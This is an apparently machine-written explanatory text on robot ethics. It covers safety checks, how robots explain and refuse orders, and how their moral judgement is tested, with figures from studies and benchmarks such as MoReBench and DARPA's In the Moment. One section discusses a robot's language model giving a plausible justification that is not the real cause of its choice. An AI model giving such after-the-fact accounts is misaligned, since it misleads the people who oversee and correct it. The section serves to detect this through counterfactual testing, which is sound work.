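The check should therefore evaluate stopping like any other action, as Winfield's table does. For emergencies that leave no time for this, engineers can prepare a fallback for each stage of the job. The care robot could lower the patient onto the nearest support before it stops, and a taxi could leave the crossing before it parks. A rescue robot that loses contact in a doorway could back out before stopping, to avoid blocking the stretcher team.

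### Last checks on recent robots

In the design Winfield outlines in Robohub's *Ethical robots*, the check removes unsafe actions and the robot's usual controller chooses among the rest. Recent systems still separate checking actions from choosing them, but the check may now be a set of formal rules or a large neural network. *VASO* (2026), for example, checks robots' skills against written rules, while Google DeepMind's planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, interprets the scene itself.

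A governor, the program that approves or blocks a robot's attacks, has about a million possible combinations of inputs if it has 20 true-or-false inputs. A computer can test them all to confirm that the governor never approves an attack that a prohibition forbids. This proves that the governor applies its rules correctly, but not that its inputs are true.

Engineers can't test a neural network on every image it might receive, so they test it on a sample. If the network passes all of 300 independent tests, they can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 1% of the time, but only in conditions like those of the tests. To show at the same confidence level that it fails less than once in 10,000 times, they would need about 30,000 tests without a failure.

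A rescue robot could use the network to interpret the scene and a much simpler program, with its own sensor, to make the last check. For example, a pressure sensor in the bumper could make the robot back away from a body that the camera had missed. Engineers can test such a program thoroughly because it deals only with quantities like force, speed and distance. For the same reason, it cannot determine which casualty the robot should help first, though it can keep the robot from crushing one.

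## Explaining a choice and refusing an order

When a robot departs from an order, or a last check blocks one, the person who gave the order will want to know why. A commander needs the reason to decide whether to send the robot back in. The robot may also have to respond immediately, and a badly worded response can make people believe the robot would have done something terrible.

### What a moral explanation contains

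Suppose the rescue robot was ordered to victim A but has stopped for victim B. Its commander's instructions allow this if A keeps at least a 50% chance of survival. Once the radio link returns, the robot could report the figures it used to compare the two plans: "Plan 2 selected. Expected deaths 0.6, delay penalty 0.1, total 0.7. Plan 1: expected deaths 1.0, no penalty, total 1.0."

An engineer can check that sum. But the commander cannot tell from it that the robot put off his order, or that A's risk of dying rose from 10% to 40%. A moral explanation has to give the norm the robot applied, the facts it relied on, and the alternative it rejected and why:

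"I stopped to help a second casualty, B, before going on to A. Your instructions allow me to help someone who is dying if A keeps at least an even chance of survival. B's breathing was failing, and I estimated that B had a 10% chance of surviving if I went straight to A and an 80% chance if I stopped to help. Stopping lowered A's chance from about 90% to 60%. I could not reach you to ask."

The commander can now challenge each part of the explanation. He may answer that the instruction did not cover this case because A was a doctor who could have treated others, that B's breathing was shallow but steady, or that a second robot was a minute behind. The explanation also includes what A lost because of the stop. Without that sentence, it would still be true but would mislead A's family.

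A robot can justify an action by naming the norms and values it upheld. A mere explanation, such as "The camera detected a second casualty and the planner changed the route", gives no reason to think the action was acceptable. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement*, a preprint, reports three experiments with 3,596 people in which justifications reduced disapproval and restored trust more than explanations did. Justifications helped even when people disagreed with what the robot had done. People still blamed the robot for the norm it broke, but they gave it credit for being able to make trustworthy decisions in general.

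The reason also has to be one that a robot could plausibly have. *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI* (Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch, 2026) criticises earlier experiments in which a robot explained a generous offer by saying it had eaten cookies with friends. A rescue robot's claim that it had stopped out of pity would also be implausible. Sympathetic wording may not help much in an emergency either. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes chatbot research in which people preferred a warm tone when little was at stake, but credited a competent-sounding chatbot with more moral agency when the stakes were high.

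### Refusing an order step by step

Briggs, Williams and colleagues, in *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, consider it critical that robots can reject commands that violate norms and could harm people. Suppose a rescuer who needs room for a stretcher tells a robot, "Move the man out of the corridor." Two men are lying there. One has a cut hand. The other may have a broken back, and the robot's instructions forbid moving him without a medic. The robot could handle the order like this:

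1. It detects the conflict by working out what each reading of the order would involve and comparing that with its norms.
2. It checks that it has understood, but asks only about readings it could acceptably carry out: "Do you mean the man with the cut hand?"
3. If the rescuer means the other man, it declines.
4. It gives the reason: "His back may be broken, and moving him could paralyse him."
5. It offers an alternative, such as calling a medic or clearing the debris on the other side.

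Many robots ask for clarification too early. As Jackson and Williams (2020) explain in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, robots that can ask typically do so as soon as they detect an ambiguity, before any moral reasoning. In their example, somebody orders a robot to punch "the student", and the robot asks whether this means Alice or Bob. The person picks Alice, and the robot refuses because punching her is forbidden. Its question still implies that it might punch Bob, because listeners normally assume that a question is relevant, and asking which student to punch is relevant only if the robot would punch one of them.

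Earlier experiments by the same laboratory found that people who had watched such an exchange thought the robot was more willing to do the forbidden thing. They also judged the act more permissible than before, so the question had weakened their own norm against it.

Jackson and Williams's remedy is to have the robot copy its model of the world and simulate every reading of the order in the copy. If no reading is both permissible and feasible, the robot refuses and gives its reason for rejecting each one. If only one is, the robot says it assumes that was the meaning and starts work. If several are, it asks only about those. In a demonstration, they told a simulated robot to get "the vase" when there were two, one too fragile for it to handle. The robot said it would get the plastic vase and could not get the fragile one.

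They tested the remedy with 80 Americans, each of whom watched one of two videos. In both, an office worker alone with a Pepper robot asks it to steal the cash box for him. In one video, the robot asks whether he means the green box or the red one. In the other, it replies that it cannot steal either box because stealing is forbidden.

| What participants rated | Difference the researchers predicted for the refusal | Bayes factor |
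|---|---|---|
| Whether the robot would think the theft permissible | Less permissible | 12,924 |
| Whether the reply was appropriate | More appropriate | 7,691 |
| How intelligent the robot was | More intelligent | 798 |
| Whether they themselves thought the theft permissible | Less permissible | 18.7 |

A Bayes factor of 18.7 means that the answers were 18.7 times as probable if the predicted difference existed as if it did not. It measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the difference. All four predictions held, but the evidence was weakest for the most worrying one, the effect on people's own norms. Nobody rated the theft without hearing a reply from the robot, so the experiment cannot show how much the question weakened the norm against stealing and how much the refusal strengthened it.

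The experiment also tested only an order with no acceptable reading. When an order has exactly one, as in the corridor, it is risky for the robot to assume that the rescuer meant it. The rescuer may have meant the man with the broken back, or a third man whom the robot has not detected. Jackson and Williams accept that a robot should wait for confirmation where a wrong assumption could do serious damage, as it could at a disaster site. Their method also becomes impractical for an order such as "Take the thing to the place", which could have hundreds of readings.

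### Which reason to give

A robot may have several reasons to refuse the same order. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, list five questions it should be able to answer before it accepts one. Does it know how to do this? Is it physically able to? Can it do it now, given its other goals? Does its role oblige it to obey this person? Would obeying violate a norm? They combine the last two in a rule:

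obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

A robot adopts a goal if it has an obligation to achieve the goal and no permission to leave it undone. In the demonstration, a goal counts as unsafe if it might harm anyone, including the robot, and the robot is permitted to leave unsafe goals undone.

A person tells a small Nao robot standing at the edge of a raised surface to walk forward. Its sonar finds nothing to stand on, and it replies, "Sorry, I cannot do that as there is no support ahead." When the person repeats the order, the robot objects that walking forward is unsafe. The person then promises to catch it, and the robot agrees.

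The exchange shows that a robot should give its reason for refusing, because the person could then supply a fact that removed the objection. A nurse might also tell the care robot that the doctor has just approved the morphine by telephone. Without such exceptions, the safety rule would be as unworkable in a rescue as "never harm a person". But the robot needs some way to decide whose word is enough, because a patient in agony could make the same claim.

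The sequence of the checks creates another difficulty. Briggs and Scheutz's program checks whether the robot knows how to carry out an order before it reaches the moral question. If the robot doesn't know how, it says so. A robot ordered to poison a patient could therefore apologise for not knowing how, as if it would otherwise have been willing.

*Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* (Hanson, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) tested which reason people want to hear when a robot refuses an order. The researchers showed 97 Americans videos in which a man or woman tells a Nao robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping colleague. The cup is empty or holds water or hot coffee, so the three actions and three cup contents give nine combinations of wrongness and difficulty. Each participant saw three combinations, watched four possible refusals after each, and chose the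 best one.

| Content of the refusal | Times chosen, out of 291 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It would be wrong | 132 | 45% |
| It would be wrong, and the robot would probably fail | 126 | 43% |
| "I cannot do that", with no reason | 20 | 7% |
| The robot would probably fail | 13 | 4% |

People wanted the moral reason in 89% of cases, and neither the contents of the cup nor the difficulty of the action changed their preferences. They were divided on whether to add the practical reason. Some thought that how well the robot can aim should not affect whether it throws coffee at someone. Others wanted to know the robot's limits, or hoped that hearing about them would stop the person from asking again. The practical reason told participants little that was new, because the researchers had already explained what the robot could do. A rescuer who may be about to rely on the robot's strength needs that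 information more.

A builder should therefore have the software check the norms even when the robot could not carry out the order anyway. All the refusals in this experiment began with "I cannot", which suits inability better than unwillingness. "I won't" would be a clearer way to express unwillingness. None of the refusals offered an alternative, so the experiment did not test the value of the fifth step.

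### Direct wording works better than hints

A refusal can embarrass the person who gave the order, and people often soften their refusals with jokes or hints. In *We Don't Ask Such Things*, Mott, Smith and colleagues (2026) tested whether robots should do the same. In their story, Riley and Sam are building a circuit with a robot that keeps score and hands out the codes for their pay. While Sam is out of the room, Riley asks the robot to tamper with the pay codes, help him cheat, join in bullying Sam or play a prank on Sam. The robot refuses in one of four styles. Each of the 200 online participants watched four videos, which together covered each request and each style once.

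| Style of refusal | Harshness (1 polite, 7 harsh) | Fit with the request (4 = matched, lower = too polite) | Likely to be effective (out of 7) | Appropriate (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 3.83 | 3.75 | 5.17 | 5.76 |
| Informal, appealing to fellowship | 3.18 | 3.39 | 4.63 | 5.24 |
| Formal, with an apology and a reference to rules | 2.25 | 2.90 | 5.13 | 6.14 |
| Hinting | 3.13 | 3.35 | 4.05 | 5.14 |

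The formal apology was the most polite style, and participants rated it the most appropriate. The two indirect styles scored lower on effectiveness and appropriateness, though still above the middle of the scale. One participant complained that the robot "didn't even give a yes or no". The results largely repeat those of an earlier experiment with 31 students who watched the robot in person.

People found the formal style too gentle for what Riley had asked, and the blunt style more fitting. The two seemed about equally effective, so a rescue robot can reasonably be blunt when time is short and formal otherwise. It should avoid hints, because a rescuer who misses one may assume the robot is already doing the job.

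Participants also wanted to know what would happen after the refusal, such as whether the robot had authority over Riley or would report him to a supervisor. A hospital should decide this and tell its staff before the robot starts work. Nurses who expect the robot to report them every time it refuses an order may stop telling it things it needs to know.

### Robots that give moral advice

A robot can also advise on a moral choice and leave the decision to a person. In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors*, Starr, Malle and Williams (2021) changed the coal-mine story so that the repairman at the switch asks a human or robot assistant whether to divert the train. They recruited 555 people but excluded some, including the 39% of those who read about the robot who rejected the idea of blaming it. This left 71 to 77 people in each group.

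| Advice | Blame for human adviser (0–10) | Blame for robot adviser (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Divert the train | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| Leave it alone | 3.4 | 5.3 |

There was very strong evidence that people blame a robot more than a human for advising inaction, but the evidence was inconclusive for advice to divert the train. Participants trusted both robot and human advisers more when they recommended diverting the train (4.7 out of 7) than when they recommended inaction (3.9). They considered the robot as capable as the human overall, but gave it less moral trust (3.7 against 4.5). A company that tuned its robot for trust would therefore have it recommend diverting the train, whether or not that sacrifice is right.

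Neither adviser in the story gave a reason, so a justification might have changed these ratings. Another experiment suggests that people want one. Participants put moral questions to Delphi, the model trained on crowd workers' judgements, either on a web page or through a humanlike robot. They rated its moral competence highly and found it trustworthy, but criticised it for not justifying its verdicts and were hesitant about relying on such systems in future.

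If a robot gives only a verdict, the person who has to decide can't check its reasons. If the care robot says it advises against more morphine because the patient had a dose an hour ago, a nurse who knows that he vomited it up can disregard the advice. But health professionals in the Dutch triage experiment found that reasons take time to read, so a robot advising in an emergency should start with the one fact that, if wrong, would change its advice.

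### Does the explanation report the real cause?

A robot's justification can restore trust even if it is false, because the listener usually has only the robot's words to judge it by. A builder therefore has to ask whether the stated reason produced the choice or the software composed it afterwards.

In a rule-based system, the explanation a robot gives can be the actual cause of its decision. When the sonar found no support, Briggs and Scheutz's program stored that fact as the reason for the failure, and the dialogue software looked it up to build the refusal. With a rulebook, the explanation can likewise be the highest-ranked rule that decided between two actions. With a cost function, the actual cause is a sum of costs, so an explanation that cites a single norm simplifies it.

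Even a faithful explanation can be wrong or incomplete. If the sonar misreads a dark floor, the robot can accurately report that it refused because it detected "no support ahead", even though the floor is there. A program that stops at the first failed check reports only that failure, as in the poisoning example. In Briggs and Scheutz's system, the part that selects the relevant facts was hand-coded for particular cases, so it could select the wrong facts in other cases.

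A language model produces explanations the same way it produces other text, by predicting what should come next. If someone asks why the robot stopped for B, the model's explanation can include a suitable norm, correct facts and a rejected alternative even if the robot stopped because B was close to the camera. If the model writes its reasons before it chooses, they can influence the choice, but this is not guaranteed.

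Some philosophers would reply that a justification needs only good reasons and does not have to describe the machine's internal process. Such a justification may be enough to decide whether stopping for B was acceptable, but predicting what the robot will do on its next mission requires knowing what made it stop. If it stops for whoever is close to the camera, it will also stop for people in no danger.

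Engineers can test an explanation by changing the fact it cites. Suppose the robot stops for B in 95 of 100 reruns of a recorded scene, and still stops in 90 of 100 after the engineers edit the recording so that B breathes normally. B's breathing made little difference, so an explanation that relies on it is misleading. Engineers should also change facts that the explanation leaves out, such as B's age or skin colour. If changing those alters the choice, the explanation is incomplete, even if every fact it cites also mattered.

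A safer design has the decision software record the norm, the facts and the rejected alternatives when it makes a choice, and uses a language model only to turn that record into sentences. A simple program can then block any sentence with a norm or figure that is not in the record. This does not work if the language model made the choice itself, because no such record exists. In that case the robot should report what its log contains, such as the order, the images and the action, and label any reason it adds as a reconstruction.

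## Testing a robot's moral judgement

A robot can report truthfully why it stopped for victim B even if stopping was the wrong choice. Testing its judgement requires a standard for the choice itself, and in hard cases people often don't agree on the right answer. Matt Turek, the manager of a DARPA research programme on battlefield triage, said that this lack of agreement rules out conventional AI evaluation, which requires people to agree on the right outcomes (DARPA, 2022).

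### Four standards of correctness

Testers can compare a robot's choices with the public's, with experts' or with the law, or they can assess the reasoning behind them.

Agreement with the public is the easiest thing to measure, and it was the main test of Delphi, the model trained on crowd workers' judgements. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar object that evaluations focus on whether models match human judgements, which may not show whether they reason well enough for real use. A model that agrees with people 93% of the time could still be wrong about every hard case. It could also copy people's prejudices, such as the preference for high-status people in the Moral Machine survey.

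Experts know how fast a casualty can deteriorate, so their agreement counts for more in triage. But if six of ten medics would stop for victim B and four would drive on to victim A, a robot that drives on isn't clearly wrong. The tester can still use the panel by asking each medic which actions are acceptable instead of which one is best. If none of the ten would accept leaving both victims and returning to base, a robot that does so has failed.

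The law gives firmer answers but settles fewer cases. The First Geneva Convention of 1949 allows only urgent medical reasons to decide the order in which the wounded are treated. A robot that treated a lightly wounded comrade before a dying enemy would break that rule, but the rule does not settle which of two equally urgent cases comes first. Scores for legality can also be hard to interpret. *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark for language models, puts illegal and harmful advice in one category, so the score for that category does not show how often a model recommended breaking the law.

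Testers who judge the quality of reasoning can pass two robots that choose differently, as long as each considered the right facts and weighed them sensibly. This approach suits cases where experts disagree, but testers may give a high score to poor reasoning that is well written.

A rescue service could combine these standards. It could count as a failure any choice that breaks the law or that nobody on the expert panel would accept, and examine the reasoning behind the remaining choices. It could show the public the results before the robot starts work.

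### Matching a triage program to one person's values

DARPA's In the Moment programme tests whether an algorithm can make the choices that a particular trusted person would make, and whether people will then delegate decisions to it. It doesn't try to establish which choice is right. Turek (2024) wants to measure trust, which he defines as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm.

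The software company Kitware, one of the contractors, published an early set of scenarios with its partners. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) describes the set, which has 62 written triage scenarios, each with several plausible choices. Cognitive scientists wrote each scenario to reveal whether the decision-maker is high or low on one of six attributes. The scientist who wrote a scenario labelled its choices, and at least one other researcher reviewed the labels.

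The researchers steered a language model by defining an attribute and telling the model to be high or low on it. In a stronger version, they collected five answers under the "high" instruction and five under the "low" one. When the target was "high", each answer given under the "high" instruction counted as a vote for the choice it named, and each answer given under the "low" instruction counted as a vote against. The best model, Llama 2 13B, matched "high" targets in 83% of cases and "low" targets in 86%, compared with about half before steering. The stronger version did not help Falcon 7B in the same way. Falcon's score for "high" targets fell from 61% before steering to 47%, while its score for "low" targets rose from 39% to 49%.

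Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025), in *ALIGN*, repeated the test with newer models, using only the simple instruction for Llama. They also tested Kaleido, a model that estimates which values are relevant to a choice.

| Attribute | What somebody high on it does | Scenarios | Llama 3.3 70B | Kaleido-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol focus | Follows the protocol even when that seems wasteful | 3 | 83.3% | 100% |
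| Fairness | Treats people alike, whatever their group or past actions | 6 | 83.3% | 50.0% |
| Risk aversion | Prefers the less uncertain outcome | 8 | 62.5% | 87.5% |
| Continuing care | Stays with the current patient | 12 | 75.0% | 87.5% |
| Moral desert | Favours patients with more moral merit | 12 | 66.7% | 87.5% |
| Utilitarianism | Tries to save the most people | 21 | 73.8% | 83.3% |

Without steering, nearly all the scores were exactly 50%. A model can score 50% without guessing if it ignores the target, because it then gives the same answer whether the target is high or low and is right for only one of them. If each scenario counts twice, once for each target, the scores for protocol focus are based on only six answers, and one different answer changes them by 17 points.

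In one scenario, a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop him. The thief's injuries are worse, so an unsteered model treated him first. The same model, steered towards high moral desert, treated the other person first because he had more "moral merit". The benchmark counts the second answer as a success because the model followed its setting, but the score doesn't measure whether a medic should ever use that setting.

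Researchers then tested the approach on people. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, report results from 64 American military medical staff, most of them combat medics. They measured four attributes:

- merit focus, or how far someone ranks patients by their moral responsibility for the situation
- affiliation focus, or how far someone favours patients from their own military unit
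- personal safety, or how far someone protects themselves when triage becomes dangerous
- search or stay, or whether someone looks for more casualties or keeps treating the ones already found

Each participant answered test scenarios and then reviewed decisions by three programs: one steered to match their values, one steered to different values, and one without steering. The steered programs were significantly closer to their targets on all four attributes. Participants trusted a program more when its decisions resembled their own, but the correlation was only 0.22 to 0.23, so similarity explained about 5% of the variation in trust. Delegators chose the matched program over the unsteered one 85% of the time, but they had to pick a program, so this result does not show whether they would have preferred to decide for themselves.

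The team also found that people's answers predicted how they behaved in a virtual-reality disaster, including the order in which they treated casualties. This matters for any test that begins with written questions, because people do not always act as they say they would.

British researchers ran a similar trial in October 2025. According to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, by the British defence ministry's laboratory, Dstl, participants could delegate to a "medic" whose priorities matched or clashed with their own, and learned only afterwards that it was an AI. Dstl had not published the findings when it described the trial in March 2026.

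In the Moment has since extended its work to cybersecurity. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) states that DARPA wants people to delegate 85% of decisions, up from 60% in the first phase. That is a risky target, because people should delegate less to a program that decides badly. A medic who favours his own unit may be most willing to delegate to a program that does the same, even if his patients would object.

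### Scoring the steps of moral reasoning

*MoReBench* scores how a language model reasons about a moral case, regardless of its conclusion. It has 1,000 scenarios and 23,018 criteria written by 53 experts in moral philosophy. In about 59% of the scenarios the model advises a person, and in the rest it must act on its own. Each criterion has a weight from −3, for something that would badly damage an answer, to +3, for something essential. A second expert reviewed the criteria for each scenario.

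Another language model then decides whether the answer meets each criterion. An answer that meets every positive criterion and no negative one scores 100. The main results cover the models' "thinking traces", the text they produce before their final answer. For commercial models, these are usually summaries of the original traces, which may have affected these models' scores.

| What the criteria cover | Share of all criteria | Average of 14 models | Lowest and highest |
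|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the relevant considerations | 39% | 52.7% | 32.1–69.1% |
| Reasoning clearly | 13% | 53.6% | 32.1–71.0% |
| Weighing considerations logically | 24% | 47.9% | 26.9–65.1% |
| Helping to resolve the dilemma | 16% | 50.1% | 27.0–71.1% |
| Avoiding illegal or harmful advice | 8% | 81.1% | 72.0–85.5% |

The models scored highest on avoiding harmful advice, partly because a vague answer can satisfy a criterion just by not recommending anything terrible. They scored lowest on weighing considerations against each other, which a robot has to do when its norms conflict. In one disaster-rescue case, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite recommended a course of action without discussing the physical conditions of the search.

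The benchmark seems to score opposing conclusions about equally when both are argued well, as intended. For 30 cases, separate groups of experts wrote good analyses that supported opposite conclusions. The two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A good analysis by a human expert can therefore score well below full marks.

The models' scores correlated only weakly with their results on tests of mathematics, coding, general reasoning and user preference (between −0.245 and 0.216), and the largest model in a family often did not score highest. But with only 14 models, a measured correlation of 0.2 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7. The finding is a good reason not to assume that a more capable model judges better, but it does not show that general ability and moral judgement are unrelated.

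In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that the low scores come largely from the criteria. They asked models to list what a good analysis should contain, as the philosophers had done. On 100 cases, three leading models covered 84% to 89% of what the philosophers had listed. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the criteria broke the benchmark's own rule against being too specific. After language models rewrote those criteria, the average score for final answers rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

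This shows that the original scores understated what the models know, but it is weaker evidence of good judgement. The very small Llama 3.2 3B covered 81% of the philosophers' points. After the rewriting, the small Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2. A test that barely separates these last two models is probably measuring whether they can name the usual considerations. Zhu and Lazar themselves write that a model could do well at this and still fail when it has to work out for itself what matters.

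### Acceptable answers for the wrong reasons

In a 2026 roadmap in *Nature*, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities distinguish moral performance, which is giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the morally relevant facts. (Malle and Scheutz use "moral competence" more broadly, for a set of abilities.) Joshua May, a co-author, told UAB Reporter (2026), "You can perform well but not understand." Models' training data includes most of the dilemmas humans have devised, along with the commentary on them, so the researchers want new questions that a model cannot answer from memory.

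They also want testers to vary the details of their questions. Deceiving one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it's for a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. A competent model's judgement should take the party into account but not the day.

Existing language models can fail to separate morally relevant facts from irrelevant ones. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) first tested models on standard written cases, and the models generally did better than people without expertise. They then wrote new cases that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones and avoided morally loaded words. According to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, several models did significantly worse than people on these. Zhu and Lazar cite another study in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%,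 even in fairly clear cases.

*Position* (2026) argues that current tests show what a model values but not whether it can apply a principle to a case. For example, a care robot might rank a patient's consent above everything else and still accept a nod as consent from someone too sedated to give it. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes measuring competence by structural conditions instead of comparing models with people, because people with different values would disagree about the comparison.

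*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) examines whether a model's justification can withstand criticism. It also discusses the "facsimile problem", which is that nothing in a language model's design guarantees that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning in that answer. Changing the facts and watching what a robot does is therefore a more direct test than questioning it.

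### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a manufacturer claims that its robot makes an unacceptable choice in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of passing all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support the claim with 95% confidence, the tester needs enough trials that a robot with p = 0.001 would pass them all only 5% of the time:

(1 − 0.001)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

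After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Any failure raises the number of trials needed to establish the same bound.

| Failures observed | Upper bound on failure rate | Trials needed for "fewer than 1 in 1,000" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | about 6,300 |

If the engineers change the software after a failure, they have a new robot, and the count starts again. Small tests prove very little. Kaleido's perfect score on protocol focus, if it rests on six answers, is compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%. (The shortcut gives 50%, because it is inaccurate for so few trials.)

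Moral test cases are seldom independent. A tester who needs 3,000 cases will probably write a few and vary them. With 30 collapsed buildings and 100 versions of each, a robot that misjudges one version may misjudge most of the others for the same reason. Statisticians estimate how many independent trials such a set is worth with the formula

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of versions per building and ρ measures how alike their results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.5, the 3,000 trials are worth about 59. Passing all of them would support a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 20, not 1 in 1,000.

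Test cases are also rarely typical of use, because the people who write them look for hard ones. Suppose a robot fails in 0.1% of ordinary cases and 20% of hard ones. If half the test cases are hard, it fails about 10% of the test cases. If only 1 in 1,000 real cases is hard, it fails in about 0.12% of cases in service. Neither figure is sufficient, because the first overstates how often the robot fails in service and the second hides how bad it is at the decisions where someone may die. The tester should report the two kinds of case separately, and estimate from the service's own records how often each occurs.

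### A test plan

A test can start with a case involving two casualties, A and B. The commander has ordered the robot to go to A, but it may stop for a dying casualty if A would still have at least a 50% chance of survival. In the basic version, B's breathing is failing and stopping would lower A's chance to 60%, so the robot should stop.

Before running any tests, the rescue service lists the facts that should affect the choice and those that should not. People will disagree about whether some facts should count. In the Moment measures loyalty to one's own unit as a legitimate difference between medics, while many people would call it irrelevant in triage. For these facts, the tester can report what the robot does and let the service decide whether that is acceptable.

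1. Change one relevant fact and see whether the choice changes.
2. Change one irrelevant fact and see whether the choice stays the same.
3. Add noise to the sensor data.
4. Repeat a sample of the cases with the physical robot.

| Change to the basic case | What the robot should do | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| B is breathing normally and is not in danger | Drive on to A | It still stops, perhaps because it stops for anybody lying nearby |
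| Stopping would lower A's chance to 40% | Drive on to A | It still stops, ignoring A once it has found B |
| B has a different skin colour or different clothes | Stop | It drives on |
| The commander words the same order differently | Stop | It drives on |
| Dust hides B's chest | Move closer, or ask if the link works | It drives on as if B were well |
| The camera cuts out for a second | Keep to its choice | It turns back and forth and reaches neither victim in time |
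| The same scene, with manikins and a real robot | Stop in time to help | It chooses B but gets stuck, arrives too late or blocks the corridor |

Testers need to run each version several times, because some models give different answers to the same input. If the robot drives past B in three of 20 runs of the basic case, driving past once after B's clothes change doesn't show that the clothes affected its decision. The three original failures also need an explanation.

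The tester should also change relevant facts gradually. If the tester lowers A's chance of survival after a stop for B from 70% to 30% in steps of five points, the robot should stop when the chance is at least 50% and drive on when it is lower. A robot that keeps stopping until the chance falls to 35% exposes A to more danger than the commander allowed, and testing only 60% and 30% would miss this.

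Changing one fact at a time is harder with images than with text. An image editor that alters a person's skin colour may also alter the lighting, and the robot might respond to the lighting instead. Testers can check for this by changing the lighting alone. In tests with the physical robot, they can put different clothes on the same manikin.

At ten minutes each, 3,000 physical trials would take 500 hours, so the service will run most cases in simulation. It can then repeat 100 of those cases in physical trials. If the robot chooses differently in ten of them, the simulated results are a poor guide to what it will do on site, however many cases the service simulates.

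### What text-only tests miss

In a written test case, the writer has already picked out the relevant facts, but a robot has to find them while doing something else. Li and colleagues, whose NoRA benchmark uses first-person video, write that almost all current evaluations test judgement and show little about whether a system's conclusions guide its actions. Video tests and the altered pictures in the ASIMOV benchmark test some of the perception that written cases leave out, but the model still only describes or judges an action.

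Written tests also remove time pressure. A model can spend a minute producing an analysis that would score well on MoReBench, but a moving robot would have gone past B by then. The facts of a written case stay fixed while the model reasons, whereas on site B's condition may change, a medic may arrive, or the robot's weight may shift the rubble. A robot may also pass every written version of the case but never face the choice on site, because it has misclassified B as debris in its camera images.
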